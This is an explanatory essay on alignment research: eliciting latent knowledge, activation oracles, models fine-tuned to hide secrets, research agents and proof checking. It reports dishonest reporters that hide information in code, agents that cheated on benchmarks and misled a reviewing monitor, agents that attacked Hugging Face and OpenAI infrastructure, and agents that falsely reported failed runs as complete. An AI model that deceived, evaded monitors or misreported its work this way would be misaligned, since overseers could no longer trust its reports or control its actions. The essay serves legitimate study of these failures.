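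Their paper describes no trained Predictor, so there are no results yet on whether the design predicts as well as a language model. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes the system as still under construction. The C$300 million will pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Bengio and colleagues suggest an early experiment that would fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective and compare its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. The full design would train the Predictor from scratch.

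## Can what the model knows be read out directly?

A predictive model may represent internally that a proof fails and still write it out, because somebody would probably have published it. The method described so far gives the user no way to ask about this. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by training a new kind of model on data that separates facts from claims. The older idea is to train an ordinary predictive model to report its latent knowledge. How to do that is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

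### The diamond in the vault

The diamond, thief and vault in the camera analogy come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the full example, an AI operates the vault's machinery. For each possible plan, a predictor estimates what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks a plan whose video looks good. Many of the plans are too complicated for anybody to follow, so people can judge them only by their videos. A plan that lets the thief put a picture in front of the camera therefore still gets a good rating.

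The predictor must represent the theft somewhere, or it could not reliably predict what the camera shows once the picture slips. Christiano and his coauthors therefore add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train the reporter on cases where people know the answer and hope that it also answers honestly where they don't. A weak AI operates the vault during this training, so any tampering is obvious.

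To work out what such training might produce, they assume that the predictor and the people both reason with networks of linked variables. The two networks may have different variables. A person may think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. At least two kinds of reporter could then answer the training questions.

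A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. It finds where the diamond is and checks whether that location is inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the plan and the predicted video from the predictor, and answers with what a person who saw them would believe.

| Case | Human label for "Is the diamond in the room?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
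| Training: the diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief puts up a picture with a visible edge | No | No | No |
| Later: a thief puts up a perfect picture | None (a person would say yes) | No | Yes |

Training corrects a network only when its answer differs from the label. Neither reporter makes any errors on the first three rows, so their scores are equal and the data can't determine which one a developer gets. Mistakes in the labels make training favor the wrong reporter. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, a human simulator that copies their mistakes matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990.

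Training might still favor whichever reporter is simpler. With a small predictor, that could be the direct translator, which needs a kind of dictionary, while the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary can grow with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the human simulator could become the simpler of the two as predictors become powerful.

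When a user asks for research, the predicted paper takes the place of the video. If the proof in the paper is flawed, a direct translator would report that it fails. A human simulator would report that the proof holds whenever it would convince a careful reader, which the user could find out by giving the paper to one.

### Two repairs and their counterexamples

ARC, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his coauthors worked, studies ELK in the worst case. One person proposes a training strategy, and another tries to describe a plausible network that would score well and still answer dishonestly. If such a network could exist, the strategy fails. Such a counterexample shows that training might go wrong but doesn't show that it usually would.

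One proposal has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could find, and the operator exploits one of them. Someone watching the video thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and wrongly concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the same wrong answer, so training on the operator's label corrects it.

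But training may only teach the reporter to simulate a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses and agrees with every label. This reporter still fails when a stronger AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. Even the most thorough observer would see nothing wrong, so the reporter would answer that the diamond is safe.

Another proposal rewards reporters for varied answers. It came up repeatedly in a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in early 2022. The contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*. The reward is meant to favor a direct translator, whose answers differ between two situations that produce the same video, one with the diamond in place and one without it. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

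Suppose a hundred predicted videos look alike, but the diamond has been stolen in 20 of them. People who know how common such thefts are would put the chance of a theft at 20% for each video. The direct translator answers "no" for the 20 real thefts. A dishonest reporter can give answers that vary just as much by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a number that starts a sequence of random choices, and answering "no" for the 20 or so videos the seed selects. On average, it misses 16 of the 20 thefts and reports 16 that never happened.

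In training, people are certain of the answers, so the random choice makes no difference and this reporter scores perfectly. Its answers also change whenever the predictor's state changes, which is what the proposal rewards.

Some contestants tried to rule this out by rewarding answers that help another AI reconstruct the predictor's state, since random answers should be hard to use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that a dishonest reporter could pass on the information in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC awarded prizes to proposals that made this harder by blocking the simplest codes, but it could still imagine cases where a reporter succeeds in using one.

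In 2021, Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

### What a solution would give the user

With a working reporter, a user could condition on facts. In an earlier example, only about one in twenty predicted papers claiming to solve the alignment problem actually did. The user could generate many such papers, use the reporter to check whether each solution is correct according to the model, and discard those that aren't. Endorsements, which are only signs of correctness, would no longer matter.

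The user could also ask who wrote a predicted text. In another earlier example, the request was so hard for humans to fulfill that a misaligned AI wrote about 99% of the predicted texts. A user who could recognize the AI's texts would need about 100 attempts to get one written by a human, so an unlikely request would take many attempts but would no longer be dangerous.

The reporter would have to be extremely reliable, though. If it misclassified 1% of the AI's texts as human, about half of the texts that passed would still come from the AI.

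A reporter only reads the model's picture of the world. Hubinger and colleagues also hope for tools that change that picture directly. A user could then make the model treat "there are no other AIs" as a fact, or give it an altered history without writing convincing documents about it. They think such tools would resolve several of their main concerns, but they don't consider them strictly necessary for their approach. Discarding unsuitable predictions gives a similar result, as long as the model produces suitable ones often enough.

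ELK would only give the user results that the model has already worked out. Christiano and colleagues count a reporter as successful if it never gives an answer that the model unambiguously knows is worse than another. They have no formal definition of knowing, but they list signs of it. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation varies with the fact in question, and this variation improves the model's predictions.

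A model that doesn't have the factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit product of two primes mentioned earlier, could still predict a news report that someone has found them. A direct translator could not get the factors from that model. Similarly, a model might predict a paper on a new alignment method, its reviews and the author's next job without estimating whether the method works. It would still be useful to learn that the model has made no such estimate, because the predicted paper might suggest that it had.

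ARC also limits the problem to straightforward questions about concrete things, such as whether a diamond is in a room. "Did a person write this?" is close to that kind of question, but "Would this training method keep a much smarter AI honest?" is much further from it, because people may disagree about what the words mean even when they have all the facts.

### Does ELK reduce to science or interpretability?

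One argument is that ELK is not a separate problem. If the reporter has to tell the truth about the world in cases that people can't judge, training it requires someone to find out the truth in those cases, which means doing science. If it only has to report what the predictor believes, the task is to find out which parts of the network stand for which things, which is interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

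Labels alone aren't enough for this second task. Someone could match the word "diamond" with the network's representation of something else and adjust the rest of the dictionary until every labeled answer came out true. To rule out such a dictionary, researchers have to examine the network itself. This is an argument for working on interpretability, for example by training a reporter to imitate interpretability experts.

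Christiano and colleagues considered a route through science, in which AI assistants help people understand the world better until they can understand everything the predictor knows. At that point, even a human simulator would give the right answers. But training a network can take fewer resources than acquiring the same knowledge through science. For example, a network that predicts how a protein folds may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why it folds that way. If somebody could automate science efficiently enough to keep up with what predictors learn, ELK would only save effort, and a person who wanted future research could already get it from the automated science.

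They reply that people may not need to repeat the science, because they can inspect the finished network. They compare this to aliens simulating our universe and handing us the code. Working out the rules of the simulation ourselves might take tens of thousands of years, but with the running code, we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that ELK amounts to automating science, but it largely concedes the claim about interpretability. Christiano and his coauthors acknowledge that they still can't say how people would recognize the correct match. This concession matters little for someone asking for research, because the most urgent questions are about ordinary things, such as whether the author is a person. A model trained on human writing is likely to represent authors in roughly human terms. A much stronger model might do better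 with concepts that people lack, in which case the correct dictionary could be very long.

### Early probes

Researchers have mostly set aside the worst case and tested whether existing tools can recover things a model is known to represent. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

In 2022, Collin Burns and others introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. They gave a model a statement and its negation and looked for a direction in the activations that assigned the two statements probabilities adding up to one, with one of them high. Truth meets these conditions, but so do many other properties of a text. In 2023, Farquhar and others at Google DeepMind inserted an invented character's opinion into each text, and the probe often picked up that opinion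 instead of the truth.

The same year, Alex Mallen and others fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes could often recover the right answer from a model that was giving the wrong one. This supports ELK's basic assumption that a model's answer can differ detectably from its knowledge. But the questions had known answers, and the researchers had created the errors themselves.

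### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built a more demanding test by fine-tuning models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they have it. One set of models gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another tailors its answers to the user's gender but claims not to know it. A third model follows a hidden instruction, such as replying in Polish, encoded in the prompt as Base64.

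A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for and got one guess for the word or the gender and five for the instruction. In the harder version of the test, the auditor received the output of one elicitation technique, along with the secret-keeping model's response, usually a refusal, to a direct attempt to extract the secret.

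The most effective techniques worked without looking inside the model. In one, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, since it had learned to keep secrets only in its own replies. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and the hidden instruction. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, probably because the training had strongly suppressed that English word.

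Tools for reading activations also helped, but less. One of them, the logit lens, shows which words the model would output if its computation stopped at a middle layer. Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results by noting that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret may not be present in the activations during many refusals.

A network stores far more in its weights than it uses on any one text. When predicting research, if it can write a plausible but wrong paper without working out the right answer, that answer may not be in its activations.

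The study also shows that such tests can easily overstate a tool's effectiveness. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned the secret-word and gender models only on data connected with the secret. This biased the activations so strongly toward the secret that the reading tools looked unrealistically effective. In the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat data.

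### Asking one model about another's activations

Words from a logit lens still need interpretation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer ordinary questions about activations, which comes much closer to ARC's reporter. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and software adds the activations to the oracle's own internal state at the placeholders:

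*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖.

Here *v* is the activation from the other model, *h* is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and the vertical bars stand for length. The formula gives the added activation the same length as *h*, so that its effect is neither negligible nor overwhelming.

The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for the words just before or after the one that produced the activation. None of the training activations came from a model fine-tuned to hide something.

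The oracles nevertheless did better on the secret-keeping models than earlier tools for reading activations. An oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool, and identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Writing the start of the model's reply worked better than the oracle for identifying the hidden instruction.

In another test, Karvonen and colleagues taught models the favorite foods, sports and other details of 100 invented people. They then took activations from "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked an oracle about that person. For the open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. When asked similar questions directly, the fine-tuned open models answered correctly more than 80% of the time. It's unclear how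 much of the gap comes from the oracles, since the name alone may not cause a model to recall that person's favorite food.

The oracles also often guessed wrong, and because they had never learned to express uncertainty, a wrong guess looked like any other answer. In *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum warns that an explanation could describe a model as thinking about being evaluated when nothing in the activation corresponds to that. An oracle can also miss something the activation does contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A model may therefore be predicting an AI author even if an oracle reports no sign of one.

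Another difficulty, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, is that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from the text alone. An oracle that did this with a predicted paper would only be reading the paper, as the human simulator only watches the video. The test with invented people was meant to exclude such reconstruction, because a name contains no information about favorite foods. It produced some of the lowest scores.

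The training has the same gap as ARC's first strategy. Some of the yes-or-no questions ask whether a statement is true, and people have already checked those statements. An oracle could learn to detect either what the model represents as true or what it represents as generally accepted. These almost always match for checked statements, but they could differ for research that nobody has done yet.

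*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to judge whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The oracle receives an activation from one of three depths of the model and chooses between the two options. The experiment presents the options in both orders, in case the oracle favors whichever comes last. To ask a similar question, a user could replace the options with "a person wrote this" and "an AI wrote this", but would first need cases with known answers to find out how often the oracle is right.

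### Elicitation without labels

If training on human labels favors a human simulator, one response is to do without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. An algorithm takes unlabeled examples, such as solutions to math problems, and searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. For example, two solutions to the same problem with different final answers can't both be labeled "correct". If the labels "correct" and "incorrect" follow a concept the model already has, the model should be able to predict each label easily from the others. Developers then fine-tune the model on the labels the search finds.

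A version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained into an assistant this way, with no human labels, performed about as well as one trained with human supervision. This shows that the model already had a usable concept of a good answer.

But other concepts, such as "what most experts would accept", also produce consistent labels that are easy to predict from one another, so this search could find a human simulator without ever seeing a human label. The opinion of the invented character misled the early probes in much the same way.

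*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests for this kind of failure. It covers methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions to get good answers to hard ones, which was ARC's starting point. All the prompting and probing methods tested did worse when the data contained a prominent feature unrelated to truth. Some also did worse when the training examples were unbalanced, and they were often overconfident on questions about values. Combining several predictors helped with some of the misleading features but did not solve the problem. Earlier evaluations used unusually clean data, so they may have been too optimistic.

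Overconfidence on questions with no available answer would be especially harmful here, because an unsolved research problem may be such a question for the model. A confident "yes" would look the same whether or not the model had solved the problem, and without correct labels to compare against, nobody would notice the failure.

### From a secret word to an unsolved problem

The knowledge in these experiments was a word, a gender, an instruction or a favorite food. Each answer fits in a few words, yet even the best activation oracle found a single hidden word only about one time in five. The researchers had put the answers into the model themselves, so they could tell when a tool was right. A solution to an open problem might run to fifty pages, with each step depending on earlier ones. Nobody would know the solution in advance, and the model might not have one.

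The experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier comes closer to research. Fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 much better at predicting which of two research ideas would win. Part of that gain may come from knowledge the model already had but ordinary questions had failed to elicit, although fine-tuning could also have taught it something new.

The labels in that experiment came from measured results rather than opinions. A human simulator would have done badly, since the experts picked the winner only about half the time. Where experiments have settled the answer, training can therefore favor an accurate reporter over one that repeats what people believe. It can't do this directly for alignment methods meant for systems that don't exist yet, because there are no results to train on. Developers would have to hope that a reporter trained on settled questions stays honest on open ones, or find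 another way for people to check its answers.

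## Is prediction safer or more useful than having AI agents do the research?

AI companies now have agents that do research. These agents are language models that run in a loop with access to a computer, reading papers, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Asking a model to predict someone's future paper is worth doing only if it is safer than using such an agent and the results are about as good.

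Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that prediction could remain competitive with agents, at least for a while, partly because they thought companies had nearly built the right kind of model already. Most of the computing power used to train leading models went into text prediction, and fine-tuning seemed mainly to direct abilities the models already had. If fine-tuning amounts to conditioning, their method only requires companies to choose their conditions more carefully. Predicting a human researcher might even be simpler than predicting the helpful, harmless and honest assistant that companies were already training. If fine-tuning instead turns the predictor into something else, companies would have to stop fine-tuning or change it substantially.

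Hubinger and colleagues expected predictors to match agents up to the limit described earlier, roughly five years of work by a group of very capable people, and agents to do better beyond it. Agents can plan, but a model that predicts people can use the plans those people would make. A predictor also has to manage its own effort, because it can't model the whole world in equal detail to predict tomorrow's posts on the Alignment Forum. It uses some capacity to predict synonyms and formatting, which affect its training score but not the value of the research. They thought this would matter less as models improved, and that a prompt could settle such details in advance.

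The method might also be useful long before a model could write a paper from 2050. For example, a model might imitate one researcher who is in a good mood and has slept well. Simulating a long series of such days could help with brainstorming, designing experiments and coding.

### Reasoning in steps

Language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps and read them back, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues thought it highly likely that any competitive use of a predictor would need it. Writing out steps divides one hard prediction into several easier ones. It also makes the text more likely to have come from a good reasoner, which becomes dangerous once AIs reason better than people, because the model may then predict what an AI would write. The user therefore has to make sure the model is predicting a human at every step.

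But a human may not divide a problem in the way that best suits the model. A mathematician might work through two small cases by hand, where a model would do better to write a hundred possible lemmas and test each one. A model predicting the mathematician would work through the two cases. The user could ask for a human whose strengths resemble the model's, but such a "human" is more likely to be an AI. The user could also have the predicted human plan the work for an AI, but then the predicted world must contain AIs. Overall, Hubinger and colleagues considered this a serious problem.

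Reinforcement learning avoids it by rewarding any steps that lead to a correct answer, including steps a person wouldn't take. But the resulting model may no longer be a predictor.

### Agents working toward a benchmark

The companies have mostly pursued agents. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, OpenAI's Superalignment team set out in 2023 to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Jan Leike, who led that team with Ilya Sutskever, now leads alignment science at Anthropic. He thinks it is much easier to build a model that does alignment research as well as people, and that people can trust to do it, than to align AI systems smarter than humans.

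Anthropic has tested a limited version of this idea. Its announcement on August 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), made a broader claim than the paper's current title. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behavior to reduce in small open models:

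- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could read it before their next attempt.

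For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has made half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which favors methods that help on all of them. For example, with shares of 50% and 8% on two benchmarks, the ordinary average is 29% but the geometric mean is 20%. If a method yields no improvement on even one of the benchmarks, its total score is zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

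For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in open-ended conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behavior. This makes it unlikely that the agents had only learned to pass particular tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours developing each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

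The agents had two advantages in this comparison, however. They could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the researchers submitted an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better. They see the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine. Agents could be useful for this even if each attempt is worse than a human's, because they cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid the researchers.

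The agents mostly varied known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature. Starting from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that testing many variations mattered more than the initial idea.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only these failures.

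All of this depends on being able to measure success. Chen and colleagues say that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. They also warn that testing for failures that appear only over days of work would take much longer than 30 minutes. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. He groups it with conceptual work, such as deciding what alignment should mean, and can easily imagine companies automating the experiments but not the benchmark design.

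### Agents working on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without giving them a score to improve. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions and had the original researchers grade the agents' papers. One question was about the structure of the personas a language model can adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agents, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments.

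The original researchers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the researchers had started with. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too early. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never tried another. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the desired kind could exist, which its reviewer called a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

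The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same weaknesses that the human experts did. The agents responded by adding qualifications to their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents misjudged their time because they learned from text written by humans, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. This is close to the 2023 worry that a model predicting a human would manage its work as a human would, and agents evidently have this problem too.

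Two papers are a very small sample. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the organizers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The organizers repeated the test on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw most of the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. The result also fits Anthropic's experiment, in which the agents received a score after every attempt that showed whether they were making progress.

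On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. In the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities. An intern in this sense could do the engineering that Kirgis and colleagues saw but still be unable to answer their research questions.

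Later tests had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents a research direction from the author of an earlier paper, so a bad choice of question can't explain a bad result. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents wrote 135 papers for this benchmark, and none met all its standards for integrity, completeness and scientific quality. Only 21 passed the integrity check, which covers, for example, whether the reported numbers match the recorded outputs. The standard is strict, since a paper fails if it misses a single criterion, and the judge was an AI model.

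In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but rated their novelty low. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still especially important for coming up with ideas.

Prediction could be most useful for supplying ideas, since those are what someone asking for a predicted paper hopes to get. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test already had reasonable first ideas. They failed at deciding what to do when those ideas didn't work, and a predictor has no real experimental results to respond to.

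### An agent acts, but so do a predictor's readers

An agent can cause harm before anybody reads its results. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI also found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Research agents need much of the access that makes such attacks possible, including the ability to run code and use a network. One agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no hostile aim but still saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository.

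Agents can also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or misled the model that reviewed their plans. None of the methods the paper reports as successes came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

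A pure predictor can do none of this, because it only writes text. A flawed paper has no effect until somebody uses it, so people have time to examine it first. But if they miss the flaw and use the paper's method to train a powerful system, the harm could be far greater than from a leaked password. An agent's paper carries this risk too, on top of the risks of letting the agent act.

Prediction also has disadvantages. Readers know that an agent's paper comes from an AI, and people can test that AI and read its code and logs. A predicted paper has an unknown author and describes experiments that never took place. An agent's account can also be false. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a test of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. But people can check such a message against the agent's files, while they can check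 a predicted experiment only by running it.

People may well use an agent to run a predictive model, and then they face the risks of both. Prediction can also be part of agent research. Chen and colleagues propose building on the system by Wen and colleagues described earlier to train a forecaster that estimates which methods will work, so that agents run long experiments on the most promising ones. Such a forecaster only has to rank existing ideas, which is much easier than writing a paper from the future, and each experiment shows whether its forecast was right.

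### Less careful teams

Even if one team uses prediction safely, others may not. Hubinger and colleagues expect competitors to copy the leading company's training method, because training is expensive and the leader has shown that its method works. They have much less reason to copy its caution, since trying a riskier prompt costs almost nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful team makes 100 requests, each with a 0.01% chance of returning text written by a misaligned AI. Its total risk is about 1%. If ten other teams each make one request with a 20% chance of returning such text, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them receives it is about 89%. The careful team has hardly changed the overall danger unless its research helps people prevent the harm in time.

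There may not be much time, because other researchers could use the same models to make AI more capable, which would bring dangerous systems closer. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to plan in advance how they will use a strong predictive model, and they count this among the greatest difficulties of their approach. Even a careful team has to keep avoiding risky questions. A member who asks about future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or looks up stock prices for the year they plan to retire, might receive a manipulative answer.

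Some of the conditions that make alignment research safer to predict could also help people who want weapons. A safety researcher might ask for alignment papers from a future in which a world war prevented advanced AI, and a government could ask for weapon designs from that future for the same reason. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that developers need strong security for the models and some secrecy about what the models can do, because learning that something is possible encourages others to try it.

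Agents raise the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. A company can restrict its own model, but not a competitor's. Restrictions can also shift work elsewhere, even within one company. After OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Increased use by other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

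### Does careful conditioning help with present models?

In a forum discussion after the 2023 paper, a critic doubted that careful conditioning was better than ordinary post-training. The critic argued that the main advantage of conditioning would have to be that users know which condition a prompt imposes. Users who try prompts until the output improves are selecting by results, as reinforcement learning does, and no longer understand why the model writes what it writes. The critic thought this understanding was hard to get, and that prompts people do understand would probably get less out of a model than training would. In the date experiments described earlier, a model could name the year it had been given while its verb tenses still reflected another one, which supports the claim that understanding is hard to get.

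The critic also argued that a useful model has to know, at least partly, that it is an AI. A model that infers this might write only as well as the AI systems in its training data, such as GPT-3.5.

Another objection was that the method could make people wait for more dangerous models. Suppose that GPT-6, still hypothetical at the time, could make safety research ten times as fast if developers used every available technique, but careful conditioning could do so only with GPT-8. Developers would have to agree to wait for GPT-8, which would be riskier because it would be smarter.

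A defender of the approach accepted most of this for existing models but expected developers to build the larger ones anyway. Those models could make manipulated and self-fulfilling predictions whatever people used them for, and training on human feedback would become riskier as models got better at hiding their aims. The defender thought these dangers were therefore worth studying even if nobody asked for papers from the future. The critic thought that post-trained models might still behave somewhat like conditioned predictors, and that developers could adjust the training to make use of this.

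Results since then support the critic about present models. Agents have found working methods for well-measured alignment failures, while the studies of predicted research described earlier mostly produced abstracts and proposals. The comparison is less clear on open questions, because the agents did badly there too. None of these studies gave an agent and a carefully conditioned predictor the same unpublished question and had the same experts grade both answers.

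## How can people check research they could not have produced?

With an agent's paper, as with a predicted one, the reader has to decide whether to rely on it. Checking a result can take far less skill than finding it, but how much less depends on the kind of claim. A computer can check a formal proof step by step. People can run code and repeat experiments, although they still have to interpret the results. They can do little more than read and think about a conceptual argument, or an overall judgment that an AI system is safe to release. A full solution to the alignment problem would probably include all these kinds of claims.

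### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical theorems and proofs as code. Its checker tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Authors can leave a gap by writing "sorry", or assume an extra axiom, so readers also have to confirm that the code does neither. If the code passes both checks, the theorem is true unless Lean has a bug. Even a misaligned AI needs a valid proof to pass, so formal proofs are unusually useful to somebody who doesn't know who wrote a predicted paper.

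Lean's guarantee covers only the statement in the code. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist. So someone has to read the formal statement and its definitions and decide whether they express the intended claim.

The written proof can also be wrong when the Lean code is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the code passed might conclude that the written proof was sound.

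OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem has similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and OpenAI's paper argues that solutions can break down in finite time. A lemma in the paper needs four extra derivatives to bound one function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the code proves a weaker result there. For another bound, the paper and the code use different formulas and different arguments.

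Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But the ideas in a proof can be worth more than the theorem, and other researchers may build on a lemma in the paper that no computer has checked.

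Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. Their argument concerns all possible texts, though, and people can still compare one paper with its code. AI can help with this. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes.

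### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI announced a much larger release on October 6, 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and released 722 of the resulting manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

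Only 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof, so human readers have to check the rest. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

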